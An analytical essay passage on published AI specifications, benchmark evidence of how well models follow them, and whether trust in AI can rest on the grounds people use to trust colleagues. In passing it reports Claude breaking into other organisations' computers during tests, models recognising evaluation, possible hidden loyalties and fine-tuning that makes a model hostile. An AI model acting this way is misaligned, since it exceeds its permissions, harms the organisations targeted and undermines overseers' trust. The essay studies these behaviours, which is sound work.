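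Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* also warns that Claude may not always live up to it, and the company promises to report departures, for example in its system cards. The document covers only Anthropic's main, generally available models, so it is a weaker guide to specialised ones.

Anthropic and OpenAI have both moved towards explaining values and relying on the model's judgement. *Claude's new constitution*, Anthropic's announcement of its constitution, argues that a model needs to understand the reasons behind its instructions to behave well in new situations, though it grants that specific rules sometimes have advantages. OpenAI reorganised its Model Spec around five values in October 2026. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) reports that the revision dropped most of the detailed style guidance and added a section on how past conversations and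 memories should inform a model's view of what the user wants.

This change has mixed effects on predictability. Specific rules are easy to apply but cover few cases. Values such as care or honesty cover far more, but when two values conflict, an observer has to guess how the model will weigh them. Worked examples could show the intended balance, but Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, complains that many of the new examples have obvious answers and so don't teach the model or the reader what to do in difficult cases. *Thoughts on Claude's Constitution*, a response to Anthropic's document, argues that models need laws just as people do, especially as the models become smarter.

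### How well models follow their specifications

Chan argues that a published specification can do harm if nobody knows whether models follow it, because people may trust a model that doesn't or avoid one that does. Two sets of tests give some idea of whether models follow their specifications.

*SpecEval* (2025) tested 16 models from six developers. Its main measure is whether a company's model follows that company's specification, as judged by a model from the same company. Claude 3.7 Sonnet averaged 84 per cent on Anthropic's constitution at the time, and GPT-4.1 averaged 79 per cent on OpenAI's Spec. The documents and judges differed between companies, so the five-point difference doesn't show that Claude behaved better. A model and a judge from the same company could also apply a rule wrongly in the same way, and the test would count that as a success.

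OpenAI's own tests, by Guo and Wolfe, cover newer models:

| Model | Prompts on which it complied |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 72% |
| o3 | 80% |
| GPT-5 Instant | 82% |
| GPT-5 Thinking | 89% |
| GPT-5.3 Instant | 84% |
| GPT-5.4 Thinking | 87% |

A grader scored each response from 1 to 7, and only a 6 or 7 counted as compliant, so some of the failures may be minor. The grader was GPT-5 Thinking, which also got the highest score, and it may have favoured its own reading of the Spec. Guo and Wolfe reduced this risk by giving the grader short, human-checked marking guides. Older models were also at a disadvantage because the Spec had changed since their training. With 596 prompts, chance could move a score by two or three percentage points, so the small drop from GPT-5 Thinking to GPT-5.4 Thinking may be due to chance.

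The prompts cover 225 separate points in the Spec, with two or three prompts for each. By the formula for clean tests, a model that passes three out of three could still have a failure rate as high as 63 per cent. These tests can therefore show that one generation follows the Spec better than another, but not that a model will keep any particular rule. They also leave out agents, images and deliberate attempts to trick the model. OpenAI runs more detailed tests on some of these subjects, and those tests matter more for decisions about high-risk uses.

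Even a well-tested specification has gaps. Chan points out that a company is unlikely to publish an objectionable aim, such as a secret loyalty, so a model could follow the public document perfectly and still have such an aim. Pressure to report high scores could also lead companies to write vaguer rules or leave out difficult ones.

A model's good purpose also predicts good actions only if the model understands its situation. Under its constitution, Claude should avoid drastic, catastrophic or irreversible actions, but in four tests it broke into other organisations' computers after being told that the network was simulated. Someone who knew the constitution might have predicted that it would not.

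### The argument from human opacity

Nobody can predict a colleague's every sentence or inspect the colleague's brain, yet offices run on trust. In 2019 the philosopher John Zerilli and colleagues asked whether people apply a double standard when they demand more transparency from algorithms than from human decision-makers. A similar argument applies to prediction:

1. People can't predict their colleagues in detail.
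2. They often trust their colleagues, and are often right to.
3. So appropriate trust doesn't require detailed prediction.
4. So the difficulty of predicting AI systems in detail is no reason to distrust them.

The third step is sound and agrees with the earlier finding that overseers need to predict only what affects their decisions. The fourth step doesn't follow, because colleagues have other reasons to trust each other. They share a psychology, have track records and fairly stable characters, and face sanctions if they behave badly. Whether the argument works for AI depends on how many of these reasons could apply to a model.

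People can predict a colleague by imagining what they would do themselves, because they share a psychology. The studies of human difficulty found that this works with models in some subjects and fails in others, but people are likely to try it anyway. Everett and colleagues report that people form impressions of an AI system's character from limited cues, much as they do with strangers, and that these impressions need not match how trustworthy the system is. Anthropic expects Claude's reasoning to draw on human concepts, because so much of its training text came from people, and it encourages some human-like qualities in the hope of making Claude's resemblance to people more real. If that succeeds, human intuition will become a better guide to its behavior, though users will still need evidence of where that intuition fails.

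Track records could be the most plentiful evidence people have for deciding when to trust AI systems. A new employee may bring two references, but a model can have a record of millions of conversations, and testing one copy gives employers evidence about every other copy of the same version. This advantage shrinks when the developer replaces the model, because the successor may have lost some abilities and gained others. Test results are also less informative if the model recognised that it was being tested.

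If a model had a stable character, an overseer could apply expectations formed in familiar situations to new ones. But a few lines of instructions can change how a model acts far more than a memo would change a colleague, even though each model version has fixed internal numbers and is in that sense more constant than any person. The insecure-code experiments also showed that a little extra training can turn a helpful model hostile. People's conduct varies with their circumstances too, so the difference is one of degree. Specifications are partly an attempt to give models a stable character, and the compliance scores measure how far that attempt has succeeded on simple requests.

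Sanctions are the basis for trust that is hardest to reproduce with AI systems. Accountants who falsify reports may lose their careers, which gives people a reason to trust accountants they have never met. A developer can retrain or withdraw a model that misbehaves, but it is unclear whether that prospect deters a model as the prospect of dismissal deters a person. Courts, customers and regulators can punish the developer instead. This gives the developer a strong reason to prevent failures, but it can prevent only those it can find and correct.

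Some philosophers would reject the comparison with colleagues. They hold, as Everett et al. summarise, that real trust depends on the other party's goodwill or sense of obligation, so people can rely on an AI system but can't truly trust it. Ordinary speakers seem to disagree. Participants in one study found it natural to say "I trust the AI" but not "I trust the moon". Lee and See's definition avoids the dispute because it requires only that a person expects the system to help. But the philosophers' view draws attention to the people behind a model, who can have obligations and can be held responsible for breaking them.

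Employers don't rely only on an employee's character and the threat of punishment. A bank may let a new cashier handle small withdrawals but require a second signature on large transfers, however honest the cashier seems. Someone supervising an AI agent can set the same kind of limit, and it works whether or not the agent has anything like a character.
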